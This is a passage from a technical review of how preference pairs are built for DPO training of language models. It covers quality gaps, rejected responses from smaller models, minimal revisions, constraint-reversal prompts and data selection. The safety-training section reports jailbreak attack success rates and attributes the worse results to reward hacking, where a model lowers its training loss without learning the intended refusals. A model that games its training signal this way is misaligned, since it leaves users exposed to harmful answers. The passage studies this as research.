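On average, Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as the student, but it scores twice as high on competition math. The gain on MATH could therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher. IFEval is stronger evidence that the gap between chosen and rejected responses matters, because the student gained 7.3 points there from the responses of a model that scored 7.3 points below it.

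The result doesn't depend on the crude rule of labeling the larger model's answer as better. When GPT-4o relabeled the pairs, it agreed with that rule on 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. The same recipe also raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 with that model's original preference data.

However, the student's average score on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the chosen responses came from the weaker model on this skill. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, and training on that pair still lowered the score to 82.0. The original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered it, to 79.1, which suggests that the prompts, which all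 the datasets share, contributed to the drop.

### How large a gap is enough?

Geng and colleagues then paired all seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, from 0.5B to 72B, with each other, which gave 21 datasets. The larger model's response was always the chosen one. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap for each dataset was the difference between the two models' average scores.

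Test scores rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then leveled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve. Pairs with Qwen 1.5B as the chosen model did worse than their gap predicted, probably because that model scores 11.4 points below the student on the 11 benchmarks.

To see how much the chosen side mattered, the researchers compared the best dataset for each chosen model. Once the chosen model was about as good as the student, using a stronger one added little. By contrast, SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger that model was. Even so, training on the best pairs with Qwen 3B as the chosen model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model.

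Geng and colleagues' results suggest that the chosen response only has to pass a modest threshold, after which the gap has a strong effect. This is nearly the opposite of Pan and colleagues' conclusion. The contrast is clearest in the two datasets that harmed the student. They paired responses from the 72B model with responses from the 32B and 14B models, so the chosen responses were the best available but the gaps were small. During training, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that this likelihood displacement is especially harmful when both responses are much better than anything the student writes, because training then discourages the good behavior in both.

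### Gaps between models and gaps within pairs

Individual pairs vary a lot around the gap between two models' averages. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee and colleagues measured both the average gap and the gap within individual pairs for reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. They trained a student model, Nemotron 8B, using 16,500 math problems as prompts.

For the gap between models, they always took the rejected responses from s1-3B, a small reasoning model, and took the chosen ones from models of increasing strength, up to Nemotron 49B. For the gap within a pair, a judge model, GPT-OSS-120b, rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

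- factuality, meaning correct use of the information in the problem
- strategy coherence, meaning a sensible overall plan
- step coherence, meaning that each step follows from the one before
- computational precision
- signal-to-noise, meaning little repetition or digression

Each solution's score was the average of five ratings. The two kinds of gap grew together. The average gap in step coherence was 0.96 points with s1-7B as the chosen model and 2.08 points with Nemotron 49B.

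Taking the chosen responses from stronger models barely changed the student's math scores but steadily improved its scores in science and coding, which the training data didn't cover. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the wider gap between chosen and rejected responses. But the rejected responses stayed the same, so the chosen ones improved by as much as the gap widened, and Pan and colleagues' explanation fits equally well. The chosen responses also seem to play a role because the student improved most in subjects where there were much stronger models to learn from. Nemotron 49B is hardly better than the student at math (94.2% against 91.2% on MATH) but much better at coding (27.7% against 12.1% on LiveCodeBench).

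Another of their comparisons is harder to explain by the quality of the chosen responses. Training on pairs that preferred s1-7B's solutions to s1-3B's, without checking the answers, improved the student's math about as much as training on pairs that preferred correct to incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. SFT on the s1-7B solutions made the student worse, while SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions helped.

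They also tested whether the gap within a pair depends only on whether the answers are correct. Nemotron 4B wrote solutions to 3,500 problems, and the researchers built four datasets from them, one for each combination of correct and incorrect chosen and rejected answers. The student averaged about 71.1% on math before training. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised this to 73.0%, and training it to prefer one incorrect solution to another raised it to 71.9%. Training it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones also improved the average, to somewhere in this range.

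Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. They may be right, but a gain from reversed labels also suggests that part of each gain doesn't depend on the label. Training may have changed something general, such as the length or format of the solutions. The team also kept the best-performing checkpoint of each run, which can make chance variation look like a gain. Geng and colleagues found the opposite effect, with reversed pairs lowering the average score.

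Finally, they ranked the s1-32B over s1-3B pairs by the gap in a given quality between the two responses, and trained on the top of the list. Training on the top 1,000 pairs raised hard-math scores by up to 2.3 points, and training on the top 5,000 came within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500. Step coherence was usually the best quality to rank by. The full dataset was therefore larger than necessary, but the paper reports no comparison with 5,000 pairs picked at random, so it's unclear whether the large gaps were responsible.

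### Rejected responses from smaller models

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (October 2026) tests the effect of the rejected response most directly, because every run uses the same prompts and chosen responses. The students were Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each student first learned to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to about 76,000 programming problems, then trained with DPO on another 24,248 problems. For each DPO problem, the chosen response was a working GPT-4o solution and the rejected response was a program that failed at least one test.

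The student's own failure is a natural choice for the rejected response, since it is the mistake to correct. The researchers compared this choice with failures from smaller models. The scores below are the percentage of programs that passed, over four attempts at each of 5,000 new problems.

| Student | Before DPO | More imitation instead of DPO | DPO, student's own failures | DPO, failures of the model before imitation | DPO, smaller models' failures |
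|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4 to 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6 to 62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7 to 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 to 67.5 |

All 18 combinations that took rejected responses from a smaller model gave better results than either kind of failure from a model of the student's own size. The student's own failures made the 7B and 14B students worse than before DPO. The researchers estimate that generating the rejected responses with a smaller model took between 1% and 50% of the computing that the full-size model would have needed.

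Much of the advantage of training on smaller models' failures is that the 14B student solved problems more reliably. The share of problems it solved in at least one of four attempts was about the same either way, at 73.7% after training on its own failures and 73.1% to 74.0% after training on those of smaller models.

The math results are weaker. On a set of 500 competition problems, the 14B student scored 83.2% with failures from a 3B model and 81.3% with failures from the original 14B model. The 72B student scored 91.8% with its own failures, and it scored higher with failures from only one of the four smaller Qwen models.

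In another experiment, the researchers mixed failures from Llama 3.2 1B with those of the original 14B model. The 14B student's code score rose with every increase in the small model's share:

| Share from the 1B model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code score | 59.73 | 61.58 | 62.04 | 62.67 | 63.28 |

About half of the gain came from the first quarter. A second series, with Qwen2.5 3B as the smaller model, rose from 59.58 to 62.63. Both series start with a run that used only failures of the original 14B model. Those two runs differ by just 0.15 points, so a rise of three points or more is unlikely to be due to chance.

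### Gibberish and shuffled code

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* tests whether the apparent advantage of a weaker model's failures extends to any bad text, by degrading the rejected responses in stages. For each student, the researchers began with failures from one smaller model. They then paired these failures with the wrong prompts, renaming the main function to match and keeping only programs that still failed a test. Next they shuffled the words and symbols of those programs, which left code vocabulary but no working syntax. In the last stage, they used gibberish of the same length.

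| Rejected response | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (more imitation) | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Shuffled code from another prompt | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Code from another prompt | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Code for the same prompt | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Using gibberish as the rejected response helped little more than extra imitation did, except for the smallest student, even though it makes the quality gap as large as possible. The gibberish also lost more probability during training than any of the real code did, so a large model margin doesn't show that the student learned anything useful from a pair. This supports the suspicion that Xiao and colleagues' very worst responses were bad in trivial ways.

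Shuffled code beat gibberish by only 0.5 to 0.7 points, but it did so for all four students. When the code answered a different prompt, roughly half or more of real failures' advantage over gibberish remained, so much of what the students learned was not how to correct a particular mistake. They seem to have moved away from a general style of bad code, which is hard to distinguish from learning a habit.

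### Why the student's own failures teach less

After imitating GPT-4o, a student model often writes programs that are almost correct. Suppose a problem asks for the largest number in a list, and the correct program returns `max(xs)`. If the rejected program returns `min(xs)`, the pair teaches the student to take the maximum. If it instead returns `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative, the pair teaches the student only to remove the zero, because both programs take the maximum and that shared part cancels.

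*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* turns this idea into a bound on how much one source of rejected responses can improve on another. The proof treats each response as a fixed list of features. It gives each rejected response a transfer score, which is positive if using that response moves the first training step further in the direction that most improves task performance. Let A be the average size of these scores, ignoring their signs, and let w be the negative scores' share of the total. Then

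gain ≥ K · A · (1 − 2w) − E

K grows in proportion to the total length of the training steps, and E, which allows for changes as training goes on, grows with the square of that length. So for short enough training, any source with w below one half is guaranteed to be an improvement. A weak but consistent source can be better than a strong, erratic one. For example, the product A · (1 − 2w) is 0.4 when A is 0.5 and w is 0.1, but only 0.2 when A is 1 and w is 0.4.

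Nobody can measure A or w directly, so developers can't use the bound to choose a model. But it implies that mixing two sources should give a result between those from each source alone, as it did in the experiment with the 1B model.

The researchers also measured the probability that the student assigns to a rejected response before DPO. Across sources, the more probable the failures were, the worse the trained student did. To check whether model size explained this, they drew eight failures per prompt from each of five models and picked either a likely or an unlikely one. They kept only prompts where the likely and unlikely picks passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. Unlikely failures gave better results for all five models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

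Probability explains only part of the difference between sources. Unlikely failures from the original 14B model were less probable under the student than likely failures from the 7B model, yet they led to a lower score (59.9 against 61.5). Something else makes failures from a model of the student's own size less useful, and the study's other measurements, including gradient sizes and model margins, don't show what it is.

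### Reconciling the results

Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues trained the same version of Tülu 3 8B, so the student model can't explain why their results conflict. Their choice of tests explains some of the conflict. Pan and colleagues' case for the chosen response rests mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where imitation alone nearly tripled the student's score. On Pan and colleagues' other tests, the chosen and rejected responses had more similar effects. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, only one of which was AlpacaEval 2.

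The strength of the chosen responses relative to the student explains more. A useful measure of this is how much the student gains by simply imitating them:

| Experiment | Held fixed | Effect of imitating the chosen responses | What made the most difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, UltraFeedback | One side, or the gap | AlpacaEval 2 up 23.1 points | Quality of the chosen responses |
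| Geng and colleagues, own answers over a smaller model's | Both sources | Average down 1.2 points | Direction of the gap |
| *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, code | Chosen responses | Between 0.2 points down and 1.6 up | Source of the rejected responses |

When the chosen responses are much better than the student's own, DPO can work largely by imitation, and the quality of the chosen responses matters most. When the student has little left to gain from imitation, because it wrote the chosen responses itself or has already imitated the teacher, the outcome depends on what the rejected responses add. Kim and colleagues' experiments are an example of the second case, since their student wrote its own chosen responses, SFT on them helped only a little, and the size of the gap between chosen and rejected responses had a clear effect.

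Geng and colleagues' 21 datasets don't fit this account perfectly. Some of the chosen responses came from models far stronger than the student, and SFT on those responses helped, but better chosen responses added little to DPO. One possible reason, as Geng and colleagues note, is that the student had already imitated strong models during its SFT stage. But Pan and colleagues' student had the same history, and imitation still improved its AlpacaEval 2 results a lot, so the choice of tests probably matters too.

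A direct test would be to train two copies of the same student on the same pairs, one copy as it is and the other after it has learned to imitate the chosen responses. If this explanation is right, the quality of the chosen responses should matter much less for the second copy, and the choice of rejected responses should matter more.

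## Experiments on differences that have nothing to do with quality

The chosen response in a pair may be correct, but it may also be longer, more polished and written by a different model than the rejected one. Because of the credit assignment problem, training can make the model favor any of these features. Researchers have therefore tried to build pairs in which quality is the only reliable difference between the two responses.

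### How a model learns the wrong difference

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" The chosen response is "Great question! The capital of Australia is **Canberra**, which dates from 1913." The rejected response is "It's Sydney." The chosen response is correct, but it also opens with a compliment, uses bold type and is longer.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyze a simplified model that scores a response by adding up weights for its features. A DPO step changes each weight in proportion to how much the two responses differ on that feature. If the differences in correctness, length, compliments and bold text are equally large, the four weights grow equally, and only a quarter of the model margin comes from correctness. Once each weight has grown by 0.5, the short, correct answer "It's Canberra" gains 0.5 points, while a long, complimentary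 answer with Sydney in bold gains 1.5. The model ranks its training pair correctly, but training has moved it towards the wrong answer.

An irrelevant feature can predict the label directly, or it can accompany a relevant one, as when accurate answers also tend to be longer. Curci and colleagues point out that a feature can predict the label within each subject even if it is equally common among chosen and rejected responses overall. Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses uses headings in 80% of its math answers and 20% of its coding answers, and the model that writes the rejected ones does the reverse. With equal numbers of math and coding prompts, both use headings half the time. But if the model being trained learns to prefer headings in math and avoid them in code, it can use them to predict the label 80% of the time within each subject.

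Huang and Goyal estimated how much of the contrast in real pairs is useful. They had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs per dataset. In the dataset where Llama 3.2 1B wrote both responses, 43% of the differences concerned quality and favored the chosen response, the highest share among the standard datasets they compared. The rest were irrelevant, such as differences in tone, or favored the rejected response.

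The useful signal may also be in only part of each response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of both responses and trained reward models on the rest. On one dataset, accuracy on a standard test was 75.9% with full responses, 76.4% with the first 40% of each response and 69.9% with the first quarter. They report that DPO also works about as well on shortened responses. An opening can reveal the answer, but it also reveals tone and format, so they warn that such training may produce only shallow alignment. Tree-search pairs with a shared prefix lack this early signal.

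### Minimal revisions

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made their lightly revised pairs to remove irrelevant differences between the chosen and rejected responses. In their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), GPT-4 Turbo revises responses from the student model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to make them clearer, more correct and more engaging. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one.

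Because GPT-4 Turbo is much stronger than the student, the revisions might help only because they are better answers. As a control, the researchers paired the student's responses with answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch. They also built two datasets in which GPT-4 Turbo or an existing judge picked the better of two responses. All four datasets used the same 32,000 prompts.

The researchers trained the student with DPO and several other losses, including their own APO-zero. Unlike DPO, APO-zero has one term that raises the chosen response's probability and another that lowers the rejected one's. The table shows the largest change in score on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The student started at about 41% on both.

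| Chosen over rejected | Shared tokens | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, June version | APO-zero, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over student's original | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Better over worse student response | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Better over worse response from other models | 18% | +1.10 | +4.30 | +0.80 | +4.65 |
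| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over student's | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

The revisions beat GPT-4 Turbo's own answers in every column, by 5.6 to 10.8 points. Imitating those answers with SFT raised the score by up to 2.5 points on the June version and 5.1 on the August version, so they were good enough to learn from. The harm came from contrasting them with the student's responses, which differed from them in many irrelevant ways.

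The evidence that revisions work better than ordinary judged pairs is weaker. With plain DPO, the student's own judged responses did better on both versions of the test. With APO-zero the revisions did better, but each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the same test. Averaged over all 18, the revisions with APO-zero still led, gaining 2.9 and 4.4 points on the two versions, compared with 0.0 and 2.2 for the judged student responses. The revisions were also less minimal than the name suggests, averaging 1,108 character edits per pair, compared with 1,258 between two student responses.

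*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes three later methods that build pairs by correcting a response. BMC makes small changes to a bad response, From Complex to Simple has a stronger model correct the student model's response, and SPAR has the student correct its own response through a tree search.

A similar idea works for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with reinforcement learning, recommends pairing single actions instead of whole attempts. For example, two attempts may reach the same web page, where one correctly sets a priority field to High and the other sets it to Low. The pair contrasts only those two actions, so training doesn't penalize the failed attempt's other steps.

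### Dividing the gap by the distance

Huang and Goyal combine the quality gap and the distance between two responses in one number, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

DCRM = ( σ(r) − 0.5 ) / ( e + p + 1 )

Here r is the gap in reward model score between the two responses, e is the number of token edits that turn one into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The metric is high when the reward gap is large relative to how much the responses differ.

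Suppose one pair has r = 0.04, e = 400 and p = 99. Its DCRM is 0.01 / 500, or 0.00002. A second pair has half the gap, r = 0.02, but e is only 100 and p is only 24. Its DCRM is 0.005 / 125, or 0.00004, twice that of the first pair.

Across the trained models, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in the length-controlled AlpacaEval score. The correlation was 0.43 for the gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. DCRM thus predicts improvement only slightly better than either distance measure alone, and it explains about a third of the variation. Some of the correlation may reflect the source of the responses, since datasets made from the student's own responses had the highest DCRM.

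They then used the measure to select pairs. From five responses to a prompt, the usual method picks the pair with the largest gap, while theirs picks the pair with the highest DCRM. Each cell below gives the value for the usual method, then for theirs.

| Student and source of responses | Edit distance | Quality gap | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, its own | 427, 370 | 0.028, 0.025 | 22.4, 22.4 |
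| Llama 2 7B, from Mistral | 526, 410 | 0.021, 0.018 | 15.5, 17.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, its own | 434, 356 | 0.042, 0.036 | 22.8, 24.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, from Mistral | 526, 339 | 0.021, 0.018 | 19.4, 21.7 |

A two-point gain on 805 prompts could be chance, but three of the four comparisons show one. Accepting a gap 11% to 16% smaller to get closer responses seems to have helped, or at least done no harm. Huang and Goyal also report a larger gain, from 20.0 to 24.5, for pairs with one Gemma and one Mistral response. In that comparison, the new method chose from many responses and the old one had only two, so the new pairs also had a wider gap.

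Selecting pairs only for closeness worked badly. With the quality gap dropped from the formula, Llama 2 scored 14.8 instead of 22.4, not far above the 12.6 it started with. The closest pairs lacked the useful differences as well as the irrelevant ones.

### Safety training with responses from several models

Irrelevant differences can do more damage in safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then trained each model with DPO on seven datasets that shared the same 10,000 safety-related prompts.

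The test used 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful if the answer got a 5. The table gives the average success rate over the six models, so lower is safer.

| Chosen | Rejected | Average attack success | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14.3% | 1% to 29% |
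| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 22.2% | 4% to 39% |
| Preferred by people | Dispreferred by people | 25.7% | 4% to 41% |
| Best from six similar models | Worst from six similar models | 28.3% | 3% to 45% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 53.8% | 30% to 66% |
| Larger model's | Model's own | 54.8% | 33% to 69% |
| Preferred by people | Model's own | 56.5% | 31% to 69% |

In the first four rows, a reward model or a person compared the two responses. In the last three, each response's source alone determined its label, and the attack success rate was at least about twice as high. Two of the rows use the same human-preferred responses as chosen. Replacing the original rejected responses with the student's own raised the rate from 25.7% to 56.5%, so the increase can't come from the chosen responses.

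Wang and colleagues blame reward hacking, which here means lowering the training loss without learning the intended behavior. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. A simple linear classifier could also tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly, but it was less accurate when both came from the same model. Across all models and datasets, pairs that were moderately easy to separate gave the safest results. In their test of response sources, He and colleagues suspected the same shortcut.

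Wang and colleagues couldn't identify which features the models had learned. One model had a 51% attack success rate. The rate was 49% when they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs with equal relevance scores. Wrong labels are another possible cause. If the student refuses a request and the other source answers it, labeling the responses by source can teach the student to comply.

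The advantage of a model's own responses over a mixed pool is less certain. Wang and colleagues also measured how often answers lacked standard refusal phrases, where a lower rate is better. For all six students, the rate was no higher with pairs from the 11-model pool than with the model's own pairs, and it averaged 36% against 54%. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more informative, because an answer can be harmless without a refusal phrase. The only result common to both measures is that source-based labels did poorly.

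Every method of building pairs led to nearly the same average score on five general tests. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem, although the models in these comparisons were trained on general prompts rather than safety prompts.

Self-written pairs worked for Wang and colleagues, but Razin and colleagues found that such pairs made models refuse less. The content of the pairs may explain the difference. Most of Razin and colleagues' pairs contained two refusals. Wang and colleagues' models had been through only SFT, and their pairs probably contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer more often.

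### Pairs built around a named constraint

In instruction-following, a developer can choose the difference in advance by changing the prompt. *MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which needs no model stronger than the one being trained, splits a complex instruction into separate constraints and deletes some of them. The model being trained answers both versions, and its answer to the full instruction is treated as chosen and the other as rejected. If the deleted constraint is a four-line limit on a poem, the rejected poem will often have the wrong number of lines.

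It also doesn't check the answers. In the paper's illustration, the instruction forbids any reference to the moon, but the chosen poem begins with "Moonlight".

*MuSC* weights each token based on how uncertain the student is about what to write next. For the chosen response, the weight is the uncertainty under the full instruction divided by the uncertainty under the shortened one. For the rejected response, it is the inverse, and no weight can exceed 2. If the two uncertainties are 1.2 and 0.8, a chosen token gets a weight of 1.5, so training concentrates on tokens where the extra constraints make the student less sure.

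*MuSC* trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with 2,000 existing instructions. On CFBench, a test of complex instructions, the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint rose from 24% to 30%. Training on the pairs without the token weights also gave 30%. The weights mattered more on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 21.1 before training, 21.0 with the pairs alone and 23.7 with the weights added.

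For comparison, the team had the student write several responses to each instruction and pair them by its own ratings. Training on these pairs gave a score of 27% on CFBench, or 26% when GPT-4 did the rating. The more accurate labels didn't help, possibly because responses to the same prompt made similar mistakes. *MuSC* also helped larger students, raising the score of a model with 32 billion parameters from 60% to 65%.

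### Prompts that reverse the preference

In their test of gap size, Huang and colleagues used reverse preference optimization (RPO), reversing any constraint that the chosen response failed.

Reversal avoids a long search for perfect responses. With five samples per prompt, only 59% of prompts with fewer than five constraints and 23% of those with five or more yielded a pair with a perfect chosen response. Reversal can make either response perfect, so each pair of texts produces two training pairs with different prompts.

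The second pair also helps with the credit problem. Suppose response A is long and formal, response B is short and casual, and A is chosen under one prompt and B under the other. Each length and tone then appears equally often among the chosen responses and among the rejected ones, so the model has to learn from whether a response fits its prompt.

When Llama 3.1 8B was the model being trained, RPO beat DPO by an average of 4.6 points across three scores on SysBench and 2.5 points across three scores on Multi-IF. For the 70B version, the margins were 7.2 and 2.2 points. The 8B model's score on grade-school math fell from 87.5% to 84.3% with DPO but rose to 88.1% with RPO, so the new pairs may also have had fewer side effects.

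The 8B comparison used 20,000 pairs for RPO and only 5,000 for DPO. When both methods used the same number of pairs, RPO's advantage on SysBench was 3.7 points at 5,000 pairs, 2.1 at 15,000 and 4.6 at 20,000. RPO's loss also requires a larger model margin when the responses differ on more constraints, so the gain may not come entirely from the reversed prompts. Some constraints have no clear opposite.

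Li, Sun and colleagues use a wider range of altered prompts. Suppose the original prompt asks for fewer than 200 words. The altered prompt can ask for:

- fewer than 300 words, which every valid response to the original also satisfies
- 150 to 300 words, which only some of them satisfy
- at least 200 words, which none of them satisfy

In the second case, a 170-word response satisfies both prompts, a 120-word response satisfies only the original, and a 250-word response satisfies only the altered one. Under the original prompt, the 120-word and 170-word responses are each chosen over the 250-word one. Under the altered prompt, the 170-word and 250-word responses are each chosen over the 120-word one. The model therefore can't succeed by always preferring short or long answers. Separate code checks each constraint.

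They trained two students on 12,000 pairs per method and averaged the results over four instruction-following tests.

| Training pairs | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 55.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 53.4 | 56.6 |
| Stronger model's corrections | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| Cross-relational pairs, DeepSeek's responses | 60.9 | 65.2 |
| Cross-relational pairs, student's responses | 55.6 | 58.1 |

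Much of the large gain in the fourth row depends on DeepSeek v3.1, a far stronger model that wrote both responses in each pair. When the student wrote new responses during training, in the last row, about a third of the gain remained. The rejection sampling baseline also had a weakness. DeepSeek wrote its chosen responses and the student wrote its rejected ones, so the source predicted the label in every pair, as in Wang and colleagues' least safe datasets.

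The cross-relational results in the table come from training on IFBench prompts. Li and colleagues also trained on 433 IFEval prompts and tested on the other 108, where Qwen's score rose from 71.2% to 90.7%. This is weaker evidence of general improvement because the training and test prompts shared the same constraint types. Removing any one relation between prompts lowered the score to between 82.9% and 85.9%, but those lower scores differ from each other by only a few of the 108 test prompts.

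### When the responses become too similar

Making two responses alike makes it clearer what the model should learn, but it can also make the chosen response less probable, a problem called likelihood displacement. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results with CLAIR are consistent with this risk. Under DPO, log-ratios first rose, as they do with APO-zero, and later fell. They also trained on the revised pairs with APO-down, a loss designed to lower both responses' probabilities, and even the best checkpoints scored about a point below the student before training. Minimal revisions worked best with APO-zero, which raises the chosen response's probability.

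However, displacement can't explain everything, because training on GPT-4 Turbo's own answers produced similar log-ratio curves but much worse test scores. The irrelevant differences therefore did separate harm. Similarity between chosen and rejected responses isn't always harmful, since shared prefixes from tree search slightly helped Kim and colleagues' models.

Prompts that reverse the preference avoid the conflict because the two responses can stay quite different. Another option is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in an irrelevant feature. For the Australian example, a tie could pair "It's Canberra" with the longer answer that names Canberra in bold. Each response is equally likely to get the chosen label, so the loss is lowest when the model has no preference between them. Ties can therefore correct a bias that pairs with larger quality gaps would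 leave in place.

Moya and colleagues calculate that a tie's push on the model is proportional to tanh(m / 2), where m is the model margin. The push is zero when the margin is zero, 0.46 at a margin of 1 and 0.91 at a margin of 3. They train first on the ordinary pairs, then select the ties with the largest margins in either direction. In their experiments, including ones with language models, these ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger number of randomly selected ties did. The developer still has to know which feature to vary, which may be difficult, since Wang and colleagues tried to find the cue in their safety data and failed.

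## Experiments on mixing, ordering and weighting pairs

Most scored datasets contain pairs with score gaps of many sizes. A developer can keep only some of the pairs, train on them in a particular order, or weight some more heavily in the loss. The best choice depends on whether a model learns anything from pairs with small gaps that it can't learn from pairs with large ones.

### The argument for mixing

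A model learns quickly from pairs with large gaps, and these pairs are rarely mislabeled. Pairs with small gaps are available for more prompts and contain subtler mistakes. A dataset with both kinds should therefore work better than one with only one kind. This argument combines separate claims about prompt coverage, learning speed, label noise, and how long a model keeps learning from a pair.

The usual version of UltraFeedback has one pair per prompt, so discarding pairs with small rating gaps also discards their prompts. GPT-4 rated both responses equally in about 17% of the pairs, according to *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025). *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ratings are no more than roughly a point apart in about half of the pairs. A strict threshold can therefore remove most of the prompts, but neither paper measures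 what a model loses when trained without them.

Some theory supports the claim about speed. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyze a simplified model with n possible responses and accurate scores. They compare picking pairs at random with always picking the pair whose model margin is furthest from its quality gap. Each random step multiplies the squared error by 1 − 1/n on average, and each targeted step multiplies it by 1 − 2/n or less. With ten responses, reducing the error to a tenth of its starting value takes about 44 random steps but at most 21 targeted ones.

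The pair with the largest error changes during training. Suppose responses A, B and C have scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0. All margins start at zero, so the targeted method begins with A and C, which have the largest gap. In the idealized setting of the proof, one step gives this pair the correct margin of 0.9. The margins between A and B and between B and C are then both 0.45, when they should be 0.6 and 0.3. The remaining errors are all in pairs with smaller gaps. In theory, then, training should start with large gaps and move to smaller ones.

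Pairs with a small measured gap between the chosen and rejected responses are the most likely to be mislabeled, but a large gap doesn't guarantee a correct label. *Less is More* (2025) paired the responses that one strong reward model scored furthest apart. Some of these pairs were ambiguous according to another reward model that does about as well on a standard test.

Small-gap pairs are said to influence training for longer because the model learns them more slowly, so they saturate later. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, training loss did fall more slowly on small-gap pairs, but it would also fall slowly if many of the labels were wrong, because the model would have few consistent patterns to learn. The high weight these pairs keep late in training is useful only if their labels are right.

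### Keeping only the clearest pairs

A higher threshold gives clearer pairs but fewer of them. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, tested this on UltraFeedback without using quality scores to select the pairs. They kept a pair if

| log π₀(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − log π₀(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻| | ≥ δ

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens and δ is the threshold. At δ = 1, the typical token has to be at least 2.7 times as probable in one response as in the other. It doesn't matter which response the reference model favors. Pairs that passed a higher threshold also had larger differences in their GPT-4 ratings, so the method indirectly selects for the quality gap.

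| Model | Threshold δ | Pairs kept | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 100% | 6.96 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 7.13 |
| | 1 | 48% | 6.97 |
| | 2 | 21% | 6.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 100% | 7.40 |
| | 1 | 57% | 7.77 |
| | 2 | 31% | 7.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 100% | 7.74 |
| | 1 | 57% | 7.88 |
| | 2 | 48% | 7.85 |

Mistral did as well with about a fifth of the data as with the full dataset, and Llama 3 did better with under a third than with all of it. Most of the differences are small for an 80-question test, and the best threshold varied between models. Diwan and colleagues didn't train on a random subset of the same size, so some of the gain could come from training for fewer steps.

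*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) trains several models on different parts of the data and measures each pair's difficulty by the loss when models that haven't seen the pair predict its label. It then trains the final model on the easier pairs, in order of difficulty. Results got worse when the selection included too many hard pairs or only the very easiest ones. The mixing argument predicts this pattern, but each change to the selection also changed the number of pairs.

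### Combining the quality gap with the model margin

Huang, Wu and colleagues point out that a large quality gap is of little use if the model already has a large margin on the pair. They score each pair by its alignment potential:

alignment potential = | quality gap | − | model margin |

A pair with a gap of 3 and a margin of 2.5 scores 0.5. A pair with a gap of 1.5 and a margin of 0.2 scores 1.3, so it ranks higher despite its smaller gap.

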